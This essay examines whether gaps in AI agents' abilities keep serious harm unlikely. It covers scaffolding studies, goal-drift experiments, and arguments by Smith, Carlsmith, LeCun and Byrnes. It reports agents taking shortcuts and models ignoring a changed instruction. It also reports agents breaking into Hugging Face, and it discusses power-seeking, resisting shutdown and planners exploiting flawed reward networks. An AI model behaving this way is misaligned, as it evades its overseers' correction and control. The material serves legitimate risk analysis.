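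AutoGPT could therefore run on its own but couldn't accomplish much, because GPT-4 couldn't be relied on to finish the tasks in its queue. METR later estimated GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes. Mowshowitz expected that people tinkering with such systems would soon find out which problems were hard for the model and which "only require the right scaffolding." He was glad they were doing it early, because people would meet gradually better agents and have a chance to correct their mistakes. If developers had waited until models were very capable before putting a loop around them, he thought, a powerful agent would have appeared all at once.

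His argument weakens any reassurance drawn from AutoGPT's failure, because once the loop exists, developers can put the next model straight into it. Although a test of AutoGPT in April 2023 was good evidence about GPT-4 in that scaffold, it revealed very little about how long autonomous agents would keep failing.

### Weeks of work

Later agents have run for much longer and produced software. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes experiments at Cursor in which hundreds of agents worked on one project. One group spent nearly a week building a web browser from scratch and wrote over a million lines of code. Another took more than three weeks to move Cursor's own product from one programming framework to another. The migrated code passed early automated checks but still needed careful review.

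Cursor's first designs failed. Agents of equal status claimed tasks through a shared file, which each had to lock while using it, and some left it locked. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. Changing how they shared the file removed the wait, but the agents then avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor eventually gave the agents separate roles. Planners created tasks, and each worker focused only on finishing its own task. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh.

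The choice of model still made a large difference. GPT-5.2 stayed focused during long runs, while Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts. Anthropic had seen a similar weakness in the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hurried to finish as its context window filled up, so engineers added resets to the scaffold. Opus 4.5 no longer did this, which made the resets "dead weight", in Anthropic's words.

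The best-documented long run took place in August 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents translated the theorem's proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mathematicians had expected this to take years, but the agents finished in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of code. A companion document, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, states that humans wrote no mathematics apart from the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally commented on priorities, such as by asking for one theorem to be done soon.

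Here too the first attempts failed, even though the model was far better than GPT-4. Agents lost track of the state of the project, and *Prove2Me* (2026), by DAPLab, the Columbia University group that built the eventual solution, adds that they duplicated one another's work. The agents succeeded after Anthropic switched to a shared graph of theorem statements, with Fermat's theorem at the top and links showing which results each proof needed. Agents could use the graph to find what to try next. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, others usually checked whether it was true, and they caught several false ones.

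So AutoGPT's main handicap was probably its model, while the early Fermat agents mainly lacked a good task list. From outside, both looked like agents that had lost their way. The Fermat project was also unusually well suited to a long run, because Wiles had already found a proof, later mathematicians had simplified it, and Lean rejected every faulty step immediately. The eleven-day run is therefore weaker evidence about how agents would do running a business for that long, since a bad business decision may go unnoticed for months.

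### Whether the goal survives

An agent that runs for weeks can end up doing something other than what it was told, which researchers call *goal drift*. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having agents trade shares in a simulation whose messages pushed them towards a competing goal. Every agent they tested drifted more when runs were long and included this pressure. One cause seemed to be that agents became more likely to repeat patterns in their context as it grew.

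Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. The instructions told the agent to maximise profit, while news and messages urged it to cut emissions, and no share served both ends. They scored drift at each step as

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{S_t - M_t}{T_t}\right)$$

where *S* is the money in shares that serve the assigned goal, *M* the money in shares that work against it, and *T* the total. An agent with 75% of its money in the right shares and 25% in the wrong ones scores 0.25. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 means that the agent has gone over entirely to the other goal.

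Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, while drift in all the newer models stayed near zero. Menon and colleagues then gave each newer model the record of a GPT-4o-mini run that had drifted and let it continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but often failed to pursue it fully. In a harder version, where the goal changed partway through, several models put new money into the right shares but never sold the wrong ones. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the trading tests.

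These results matter for long runs because each handover can pass on a mistaken idea of the goal along with useful notes. Cursor still relied on periodic fresh starts to combat drift. In the Fermat project, the goal stayed at the top of the graph, in a form that agents' summaries could not distort.

The experiments are small, though. They ran for only thirty or forty steps, which is very short compared with Cursor's three-week run, and used models from 2025 or earlier. A version set in an emergency room suggested that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the setting. Perrier and Bennett (2025) had objected in *Position* that people design and deploy language model agents as though they were normal agents that can sustain coherent goals. Their objection now looks too broad for a single agent with clear instructions, but about right for a chain of agents.

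Drift is to some extent a safety feature. Menon and colleagues point out that an agent that can't stick to a goal can't carry out a long deception. But customers want agents that stay on task, so developers have a strong incentive to remove this protection. Drift also doesn't make agents easier to correct. In one test, the researchers changed the instructed goal partway through from profit to low emissions, and the standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit.

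### Computers, power and money

All of these agents ran on machines that people owned, powered and paid for. The Fermat run produced about six billion tokens over 11 days, more than 6,000 a second, at Anthropic's expense. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on computing for coding agents. An agent that spent that much every day would have to earn over $8 million a year to cover its costs, though one that ran only once each morning to follow up on unpaid invoices would need very little.

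Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, suggested in 2023 that the ultimate test for such an agent "is to make money." Mowshowitz said that for the result to be worrying, the agent would have to cover its own costs, and its earnings couldn't be capped at some small amount. It might then be able to reinvest its earnings and seek more resources. The runs at Cursor and Anthropic didn't test this, because neither set of agents had to find or pay for its own computers.

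The claim that language models are inert now holds only in the sense that an agent depends on an account someone else controls. That person can stop the agent by closing the account, but this is a protection only if they notice that something is wrong and want to stop it. A firm whose agent makes money will keep paying to run it, and an agent with a willing sponsor can keep running without being able to support itself.

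## How much scaffolding adds to a model

AutoGPT had a working loop, but its model was too weak. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem had a strong model and still failed until Anthropic changed their scaffold. So when a model fails a test, a better scaffold might or might not change the result. Premise 1 depends on whether it would, because the premise has to cover the best agent somebody could build on the model, and people can rewrite a scaffold much faster than they can train a new model.

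### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a mathematics test may represent a very different amount of progress from ten extra points on a general-knowledge test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares improvements by converting them into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the technique.

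Suppose a model that took an amount of compute *C* to train scores 40% on a test, and 55% once it can use a calculator. If a model without a calculator needs training compute *C′* to reach 55%, then

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

If *C′* is five times *C*, the calculator is worth a fivefold increase in training compute on that test.

Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running their own experiments, for cases where some technique let a small model beat a larger one. Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers *fine-tuned*, or gave a short extra round of training, to call tools such as a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. On questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain there was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase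 in training compute. On translation it improved very little, although it could call a translation system.

The survey sorts these techniques into five kinds. The table gives one example of each.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
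| Prompting | Asking for a chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among answers | A fine-tuned checker rates 100 attempts | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

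Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. The fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Several techniques save on training but make every answer more expensive, which is a serious drawback for a company with millions of users but matters much less to someone who needs a dangerous task to succeed once.

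The measure assigns an enormous gain to any technique that improves the score on a test where extra training compute hardly helps. One of the survey's extrapolations, for a mathematics test, gave a gain of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues considered some of these figures implausible. The researchers who invent a technique also tend to report the tests on which it does best. For most agents, the measure is meaningless, because a bare model can't browse the web or run code however much compute went into training it. The survey is good evidence that cheap additions can matter a great deal, but it can't show how much an agent's scaffold contributes.

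### Scaffold or model

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of agents' scores and costs, allows a more direct comparison because it runs the same models in more than one scaffold. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) analyses its data on 18 models. Most of the benchmarks pair a general scaffold with a specialist one designed for that kind of task. In the strongest cases, switching from the general to the specialist scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so such a switch is worth roughly two years of progress.

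The same scaffold can affect models differently. On a benchmark of scientific programming, a scaffold that has the model debug its own code consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require browsing and reading files, a specialist scaffold helped some models and made others worse. After switching to the specialist scaffold, any two models had only a 58% chance of staying in the same order, little better than the 50% expected by chance.

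Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much scaffolds and models explain the variation in accuracy. Price and benchmark together explained about 52% of it. Adding the scaffold to those two factors improved the fit more than adding the model did.

The researchers note substantial caveats. Almost every comparison uses the same general scaffold as its baseline, and a worse baseline would have made all the other scaffolds look better. The specialist scaffolds may work well on their own benchmarks and little else. Most scaffolds were also tested on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell whether a high score reflects a good scaffold or an easy test.

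Exgentic, an IBM study, reached the opposite conclusion, that the choice of model explained more of the variation than the choice of agent design, although design still made a difference for any given model. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, describes the study as comparing five agent designs and five models on six benchmarks, without tailoring the agents to each benchmark.

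Both findings can be right because the studies compared different kinds of scaffolds. Exgentic's designs all had to work on every benchmark, so none could be tailored to just one. The leaderboard compares specialist scaffolds with a general one, so the scaffolds can differ more.

Controlling for price also changes the question. Suppose a strong model scores 80% at $10 a task and a weak one scores 60% at $1. Without a price control, the analysis attributes the 20-point difference to the choice of model. With one, it can attribute the difference to price instead, so the choice of model appears to matter little. Gundlach and colleagues were therefore asking what gets the most accuracy for a given amount of money, and a scaffold that wastes tokens does badly by that standard. Someone worried about what an agent can do at all should care less about price.

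*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed nearly 30,000 attempts from the leaderboard without controlling for price. It found even odds that overall performance varies more between models than between scaffolds. Scaffolds probably had the larger effect on which tasks an agent solved, even when the total score stayed about the same. The agreement between model rankings under two scaffolds also varied widely by benchmark, from 0.15 on a web-browsing test to 0.85 on a test of reproducing research, where 1 is perfect agreement.

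Whether the scaffold or the model matters more therefore depends on which models and scaffolds are compared. A sample that runs from GPT-4 to GPT-6 will make the model look decisive, while a sample of similar models in very different scaffolds will make the scaffold look decisive. For premise 1, it is more useful to measure how much a single model's score changes when its scaffold changes.

### One model, several scaffolds

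The cleanest way to separate a scaffold's contribution from the model's is to run every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses this design for scientific work and notes that researchers rarely separate the two. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) used it for general-assistant questions and registered the predictions before collecting the data.

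Starace tested five models in three scaffolds. The first was ReAct, the basic agent loop with no added structure. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without using tools, then carried it out in a fresh context.

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with its worst scaffold, ReAct, and 84% with its best. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Anthropic's models fitted that prediction on the easier questions, where the difference between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, the smallest model, 13 for Sonnet and only 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the differences were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, gained the most from a better scaffold. The choice of scaffold may matter little on tasks a model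 finds easy but more on tasks near the limit of its ability. However, GPT-5.5's scores on the harder questions differed by only 6 points, so this pattern doesn't hold for every company's models.

The 28-point figure leaves out attempts that failed because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models, and counting those as wrong answers lowers it to 14. ReAct also had a different web tool from the other scaffolds and no text editor. With Opus, the two structured scaffolds had almost the same estimated advantage over ReAct, so the difference in tools may account for much of the gap. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money, and a scaffold that imposes a plan may add less to a model that already reasons at length.

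Small samples make other large differences hard to interpret. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on customer-service tasks by 27 points. But that difference amounts to four tasks out of 15, and chance alone could move the score by about half as much.

Differences between good general scaffolds seem to be smaller. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in their developers' own coding scaffolds. Neither model's time horizon differed significantly from the one METR had measured with its general scaffolds. Claude Code beat the plain ReAct loop in 50.7% of statistical resamplings, nearly a tie. Companies design these products for a user who checks in now and then, but METR ran the agents without a user, and GPT-5 ended many runs by offering further help.

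*PostTrainBench* (2026), which has agents train other language models, is more favorable to developers' scaffolds. They consistently beat OpenCode, a general scaffold, when running the same model, except with Opus 4.5, where the two nearly tied. However, the researchers ran each OpenCode configuration only once. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that training a model inside its developer's own scaffold may give the company an advantage that outsiders can't easily copy, but their data can't confirm this.

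### A small model with three jobs

If scaffolds could replace training, a small model with a good scaffold should be able to match a large one. *Three Roles, One Model* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano et al., 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-weight model that runs on a single graphics card. It used the AppWorld benchmark, which consists of multi-step tasks across nine connected apps.

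The plain agent often called an app's function without reading the documentation, got an error and started guessing. The failed calls filled its context window, and it lost its login token. McClendon and colleagues therefore used the same model in three roles. One instance summarised the history and copied out login tokens word for word. Another chose the next action. A third corrected the code, seeing only the relevant documentation and the latest error, so that earlier failed attempts could not mislead it.

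With the scaffold, the model's success rate rose from 5.4% to 8.9%, or from nine to 15 of 168 tasks. For a compressed version of the model, which stores its weights less precisely but has a longer context window, the rate rose from 3.0% to 5.9%. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so the true improvement could be much smaller. Neither version solved any of the hardest tasks with the scaffold. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, had solved 48.8% of the tasks in the benchmark's original evaluation.

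The remaining failures are more informative than the scores. In the compressed version, failures from incorrect function calls fell from 29 to 15, while failures of reasoning or planning rose from 43 to 54. McClendon and colleagues think the model made fewer careless mistakes and so more often got far enough for its poor planning to matter, not that it had become worse at planning. A language model classified the failures, so the counts are approximate, but they suggest that this scaffold could fix careless errors and do little for a model that cannot work out what to do.

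### From outside aid to trained ability

Many abilities start out in the scaffold or the prompt, and developers later train them into the model. Chain of thought is an example. As Davidson and colleagues recount, researchers found in 2022 that models solved more problems when the prompt contained worked examples with the reasoning written out. The weights hadn't changed, and the person writing the prompt supplied the method. Other researchers soon fine-tuned a model on reasoning it had written itself, and it improved even without the special prompt. By 2024, OpenAI's o1 wrote out long reasoning without being asked.

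Typically, engineers build an aid because the model fails without it. Developers then use the successful attempts it produces as training examples, or run reinforcement learning with the aid in place. The next model does more of the work unaided, and engineers can remove the aid, as with the context resets that Anthropic found unnecessary once it had Opus 4.5. *AutoScaffold* (2026) turns this into a deliberate training method. A teacher model designs temporary aids based on how a student model's training is going, then revises or withdraws them. The goal is a student that performs well without aids.

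The best-documented case is scaffolding for building machine-learning systems. A language model that can only answer in text can't run the code it writes, so researchers built programs that ran the code, returned the errors, stored earlier attempts and selected which one to improve next. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested how much of this scaffolding current models still need.

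Letting the model read files, write files and run commands produced by far the largest improvement. Once it could do that, adding elaborate search rules or teams of agents brought no statistically significant further gain. A single plain agent that worked for up to 24 hours matched or beat four elaborate published scaffolds in every comparison that used a frontier model. Its logs show that it searched in much the same way the older scaffolds had required, by trying new ideas and refining the better ones. With Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, one of the elaborate scaffolds did better on average, but the difference was within the margin of error.

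Brilliantov and colleagues think training models to work as coding agents now provides the gains that older scaffolds used to provide. They compared finished models, so they can't separate the effect of that training from everything else that improved between generations. But their explanation fits a study they cite, which found no significant improvement across 35 releases of software-engineering scaffolds when the model stayed the same.

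Some aids are harder to train into a model. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, study the problem of finding a route through a network of one-way links. The model only has to determine whether one point links directly to another. The scaffold keeps a list of the points reached so far and queries the model repeatedly until it finds the destination or runs out of points. Gai and colleagues proved that, if a widely believed conjecture is true, the whole search exceeds the limit Merrill and Sabharwal found on what a model can compute in a single pass.

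Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.6% on competition mathematics in a scaffold that called it 85 times per problem. After training on records of those runs, it scored only about 36% in a single attempt without the scaffold. A larger model, with four billion weights, closed the gap. On simpler tasks, a longer chain of thought also closed it, and a model of the original size could learn a scaffold that was simple enough. A scaffold can therefore remain useful for one model even though developers can train its benefit into the next, which is often larger or reasons for longer.

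Recent models still benefit from some scaffolding. Rodionov tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. A scaffold designed for these games beat a general agent even with GPT-5.6-sol, although the scaffold supplied no extra rules or solutions. In one experiment, Rodionov had a short script restart each game after a loss instead of leaving that to the model. This closed between a third and three-fifths of the gap, even though the general agent already had instructions for restarting. Scaffolds evidently help partly by reliably doing things the model can do but sometimes doesn't.

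### Which gaps scaffolds close

A gap closes mainly through scaffolding if a model can do the task without retraining once someone changes the software around it. It closes mainly through training if similar software works only with a newer model. The gaps covered so far divide roughly as follows.

| Gap | What mainly closed it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No access to records or earlier sessions | Scaffold | Retrieval and saved notes work with unchanged weights |
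| Texts longer than the context window | Scaffold | A model that calls itself can handle inputs ten times as long |
| Waiting for a human prompt | Scaffold | A timer and a task list are enough |
| Classical planning | Training | GPT-5 solves large problems without the checker that GPT-4 needed for small ones |
| Finishing long tasks | Training | METR's time horizons rose from minutes to many hours, while changing scaffolds made little difference |
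| Learning a skill on the job | Neither, so far | Notes carry facts better than skills, and repeated training causes forgetting |

The model's and the scaffold's contributions overlap. GPT-5 can't attempt METR's tasks without a scaffold, and even a good scaffold works only if the model can follow its instructions. METR compared one working scaffold with another, so its result doesn't mean that a model without a scaffold would have done as well.

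The distinction affects how long a gap lasts. If a scaffold can close the gap, premise 1 may already be false for someone who has built that scaffold. There is better reason to expect a given model to keep a limitation that takes training to remove. Nobody has shown a scaffold that lets an eight-billion-weight model match GPT-4o on AppWorld, for example. Such a limitation offers protection only until a better model comes out, which for long tasks has recently meant months. Fine-tuning is also cheap enough that anyone with a copy of the weights can try it, so a downloadable model can gain abilities after its release that its developer never tested.

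## Whether serious harm needs the missing abilities

Some of the remaining gaps may last for years, but they keep the risk low only if premise 4 is true and serious harm requires the AI system itself to have the missing ability.

### Four routes to harm

The table covers four ways AI could do serious harm and what each demands of the AI system itself.

| Route | Lasting memory | Planning | Running unprompted | Continual learning | Physical action |
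|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a human attacker make a biological weapon | No, the attacker keeps notes | Little, the attacker plans | No | No | No, the attacker or an automated laboratory does the work |
| Cyberattack | Saved notes are enough | Yes, on computers | Yes, for long attacks | No | No |
| Accident in a system people depend on | No | No | No | No | No, the machines are already in place |
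| Acting against human control | Yes, or very good notes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Only to do without people for good |

In biology, a model's role is to answer questions, including why an experiment failed. Researchers consulted virologists to write a very hard test of this kind of laboratory troubleshooting. Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* cites a *Time* report that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. Both models are now old. To make a weapon, someone would still have to get the materials and do the laboratory work, and the test didn't measure how much a model would help a beginner with that. But a model can help with troubleshooting without lasting memory or a body.

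In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in a cyberattack. Their shared written record served as their memory, and the attack required no physical action.

Accidents require the least ability from an AI system, and a missing ability can make them more likely. LeCun said in a lecture reported by Brown University (2026) that acting without being able to predict the consequences is "a very bad way to produce an action" and "might be dangerous". He was criticizing agents built on language models. Companies already use such agents, so his criticism is a reason for concern about accidents rather than reassurance.

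### Smith's two essays

Noah Smith defended premise 4 in a 2023 essay for Noahpinion. He listed ways the human race could die out fairly quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons, mass suicide, killer robots and environmental collapse, and asked how a program that only talks could cause each of them.

He thought it would be absurd to launch missiles based on a chatbot's text. If a government put AI in charge of them, it would use some numerical algorithm, and progress in language models would not affect that risk. Robots, he wrote, don't act by reading text. A model might teach terrorists to make a weapon, but only by repeating what it had read, which they could also find with a determined search of the literature. It might also give them a made-up step that caused an explosion and killed them.

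Persuasion was the remaining route to serious harm. Smith accepted that a model might talk people into destroying themselves, but cults and despots already do this. He argued that if the safeguards on the worst weapons can't withstand human madness, we are in trouble with or without language models. A rogue model would also have to attempt mass destruction early, because smaller misdeeds would put people on their guard.

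In February 2026 Smith wrote in Noahpinion that his old argument still holds for chatbots, but that he had made it about LLMs in general, and chatbots are only one way to use them. He had missed that code is also a language, and an easier one to learn because a computer can check whether a program works. Models can now write and run code from start to finish without a person. This took large technical advances that hadn't been made in early 2023, but he says he should have seen it coming.

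He wrongly assumed that text does nothing until a person reads it. Banks, laboratories and robots all run on written instructions. Once software called a scaffold carries out what a model writes, producing only text no longer limits the model much.

The new essay also adds a route that was missing from the 2023 list. Nearly all farm machinery in rich countries runs on software, and Smith expects AI to write all of it before long. If a malicious update or something else then stopped that software from working, people would begin to starve within weeks, and there might be too few human programmers left to repair it. He cites an Anthropic trial in which software developers who used AI while learning a new programming library scored 17% lower on a quiz about it than those who coded by hand. Smith doesn't rank this danger high, because several companies make AI and people could probably use one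 system to repair the damage done by another. But he admits that he should have thought of it in 2023, since E. M. Forster published a famous story on the theme in 1909. Ruling out each disaster on a list doesn't show that risk is low if the list is incomplete.

Smith's greatest fear is now bioterrorism. He imagines a terrorist who strips the safeguards from a nearly state-of-the-art model, has it design a hundred viruses in simulation, and has it hack automated laboratories to produce them. He says he doesn't know whether this is possible. The attack would require much better simulations and more automated laboratories than exist today, but the AI would not need lasting memory or any wish of its own to do harm.

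Smith still considers a takeover by machines remote. To do without humans, an AI would have to control mining, chip factories, data centres and the manufacture of robots. Robotics is still rudimentary, and he thinks AI also needs new algorithms ("long memory, for one") before it could survive alone. But he is much more worried than in 2023 because he has found routes to catastrophe that don't require these missing abilities.

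### Carlsmith's three conditions

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith analysed the fourth route in a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems that combine three properties:

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
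- *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: that model is good enough to predict what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people, for example by preventing them from switching the system off.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't itself planning unless it chose the words to advance some objective.

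Carlsmith worries that a system with all three properties would probably have a reason to seek power whatever its objective, because power helps with almost anything. His argument requires only an objective that the system can pursue better with more resources and without interruption. It would therefore apply even if, as LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019, intelligence does not bring with it a drive to dominate. A system seeking power would also work against people trying to undo the damage, unlike radioactive contamination, which is only hard to clean up. Carlsmith first put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and raised his estimate to over 10% a year later.

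Carlsmith's conditions don't include several abilities that critics say AI lacks. He says he does not assume that the system learns after its release, has long-term objectives, or pursues anything when nobody has given it a task. He also doesn't require any particular means of acting in the world, so a system that only answers questions could meet his conditions. A system without these abilities might find it harder to take power, and Carlsmith thinks his conditions are necessary for a system to be dangerous, without claiming they are sufficient. Still, anyone who wants to rule out his scenario because AI lacks some ability has to show that it lacks planning, strategic awareness or sheer competence. The evidence that AI can't plan is much weaker than it was when he wrote.

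### When a person supplies the rest

Carlsmith worries less about systems that don't seek power, because they can do harm only with the power they already have and don't resist when people try to stop them. He finds it hard to see why people would fail to contain the problem before it became existential.

That argument is good for a faulty program but weaker when a person is directing the system. A human attacker can choose the target, decide when to hide and find a way around each countermeasure. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, had no objectives or understanding of its own. The people behind it supplied both and spent years preparing the attack. A model that outperforms experts at hacking or virology could be used in the same way without meeting Carlsmith's second and third conditions.

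The attacker and the model together have all three properties, as a defender of Carlsmith can point out, but this doesn't help premise 4, because the model's own inability to plan doesn't protect anyone when the attacker can plan. Relying on people does limit an attack. Conspirators have to communicate and buy things, which gives the police a chance to catch them, and one person can direct only so many agents at once. An autonomous system might escape those limits and do more damage, but an attack led by a person demands less of the AI and so could come sooner.

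Most such attacks would fall far short of ending humanity. The main exception is biological attacks, because a pathogen spreads without further help. Carlsmith notes that pathogens resemble his power-seeking agents more closely than radioactive contamination does. Critics can defend premise 4 by restricting "serious harm" to a takeover by AI. They can then conclude only that a takeover is unlikely, which is close to Newport's position, and their argument no longer covers the harms in the first three rows of the table.

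### The systems LeCun wants to build

The missing abilities matter most for a takeover, and LeCun is working to build AI that has them. In *World Models*, LeCun (2026) lists most of what he says language models lack among the aims of his company, AMI Labs. Its systems are meant to have four kinds of persistent memory, carry out long chains of reasoning, and adapt quickly to tasks they weren't trained on. They are also meant to be "controllable and safe".

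From the present state $s_t$ and a possible action $a_t$, the system's world model predicts the next state, $s_{t+1}$. Before it acts, the system searches for the sequence of actions that gives the lowest total of

$$C_{\text{task}}(s_n) + \sum_{t=1}^{n} C_{\text{guard}}(s_t)$$

The first term measures how far the final state is from completing the task. The second adds a penalty for every predicted state along the way that breaks a safety rule, or *guardrail*. Suppose a robot has to clear a dinner table. Pulling off the tablecloth would be quickest, but the world model predicts broken glass on the floor, which carries a large penalty. The robot instead carries the glasses to the kitchen one at a time, because that has a lower total. For longer tasks, a higher level sets goals for the level below. In LeCun's example of a trip from his New York office to Paris, the upper level sets the goal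 of getting to the airport, and a lower level plans how to get a taxi.

LeCun thinks this design would be safer than a language model. A language model refuses dangerous requests because developers have fine-tuned it to do so, and an unusual prompt may get past that training. 박 reported that LeCun said in Seoul that fine-tuning can keep language models from giving dangerous answers, but his earlier lecture slides called for safety "by design, not by fine-tuning" (LeCun, 2024). In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he argues that if engineers hard-wire the objectives, the system "by construction" cannot produce an output that breaks the guardrails. He also draws a comparison with aircraft safety, and TIME's editors add that thousands of passengers died while that industry learned how to protect them. LeCun concedes that nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system yet, and so nobody has begun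 to solve the problem of making one safe.

Checking every plan before carrying it out is an advantage, but the guarantee covers only what the system predicts and what its guardrails measure. If the world model fails to predict the broken glass, or the guardrail doesn't count it as harm, the robot will pull the tablecloth.

### Byrnes on the guardrails

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how human-level AI will work. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes examined the 2022 paper in which LeCun first set out the design. The paper describes a component called the *intrinsic cost*, which measures the system's discomfort as a single number and which the system can't change. Low energy reserves or damage would raise the number. Seeing people happy would lower it, which LeCun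 hopes would give the system something like empathy.

Byrnes first objects that some of these drives work against human control. A system built to avoid running out of power has a reason to secure its own supply if it predicts that its owners may not recharge it. Removing such drives would not be enough, because an ordinary goal such as designing a better solar cell gives the system similar reasons to gather resources and avoid interruption.

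Byrnes's second objection is that nobody knows how to write the kindly drives. LeCun's paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes sketches one way to write them. People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers train a network to predict these ratings, freeze it and build it into the robot. The planner then searches for situations that the network rates highly. These might include a ward of people strapped to beds on heroin drips, all thanking the robot, or a film with odd textures that happen to raise the rating.

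Freezing the network stops the system from changing its ratings, but the system can still find cases where the ratings are wrong, and a more capable planner finds more of them because it searches more widely. This is a serious problem for any guarantee "by construction", though Byrnes was guessing at the details of what LeCun had in mind. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, written in reply, suggests changes to the architecture that might answer the criticism. Byrnes also thinks a solution is possible in principle, because most people care about others and something in their brains must produce that. But neither LeCun nor his critics have written down objectives they can show are safe in a highly capable system.

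### A successor with little warning

Byrnes agrees with LeCun that language models will not reach superintelligence, no matter what scaffolds or further training they get. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says they will never found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. He estimates that over 95% of people working on AI safety disagree with him. But he draws the opposite conclusion from LeCun about future risk.

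Humans can build such companies, so some learning algorithm makes it possible. Byrnes thinks the algorithm is fairly simple, because the brain's design has to fit into a small genome, and that researchers will find it, probably in 5 to 25 years. He guesses that training a human-level system from scratch would then take about one gaming graphics card. Turning a seemingly irrelevant system into a superintelligence might take zero to 30 person-years of research. Tens of thousands of people and organisations could do it, and governments monitoring giant data centres would see little of it.

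He also expects the new systems to be more dangerous. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that a language model gets most of its ability by imitating human text, and picks up ordinary human decency along with it. In an example with invented figures, an untrained model has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a hard mathematical proof correctly. Training on text raises this to 0.1%, and all the later training raises it to 30%. In orders of magnitude, text accounts for nearly all the improvement, and later training mostly selects among things people might have written. A brain-like system would learn from reward. It would observe people and learn what they do and want, but that alone would give it no reason to copy them. It would also keep learning without supervision, which Byrnes thinks would make it even harder to keep safe.

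The brain is proof that a better learning algorithm exists, but not that anyone will find it soon or that it will run on a gaming graphics card. Byrnes bases his estimate of computing power largely on his own views about what the brain computes, and he concedes that very profitable technologies seldom arrive in a sudden leap. To show that an idea can go undiscovered despite large rewards for finding it, he pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, then an unsolved problem in mathematics. A proof found with AI settled it in November 2026. The proof weakens his prediction that language models will be no more than a handy tool in the search for their successor, but it makes an early successor more likely.

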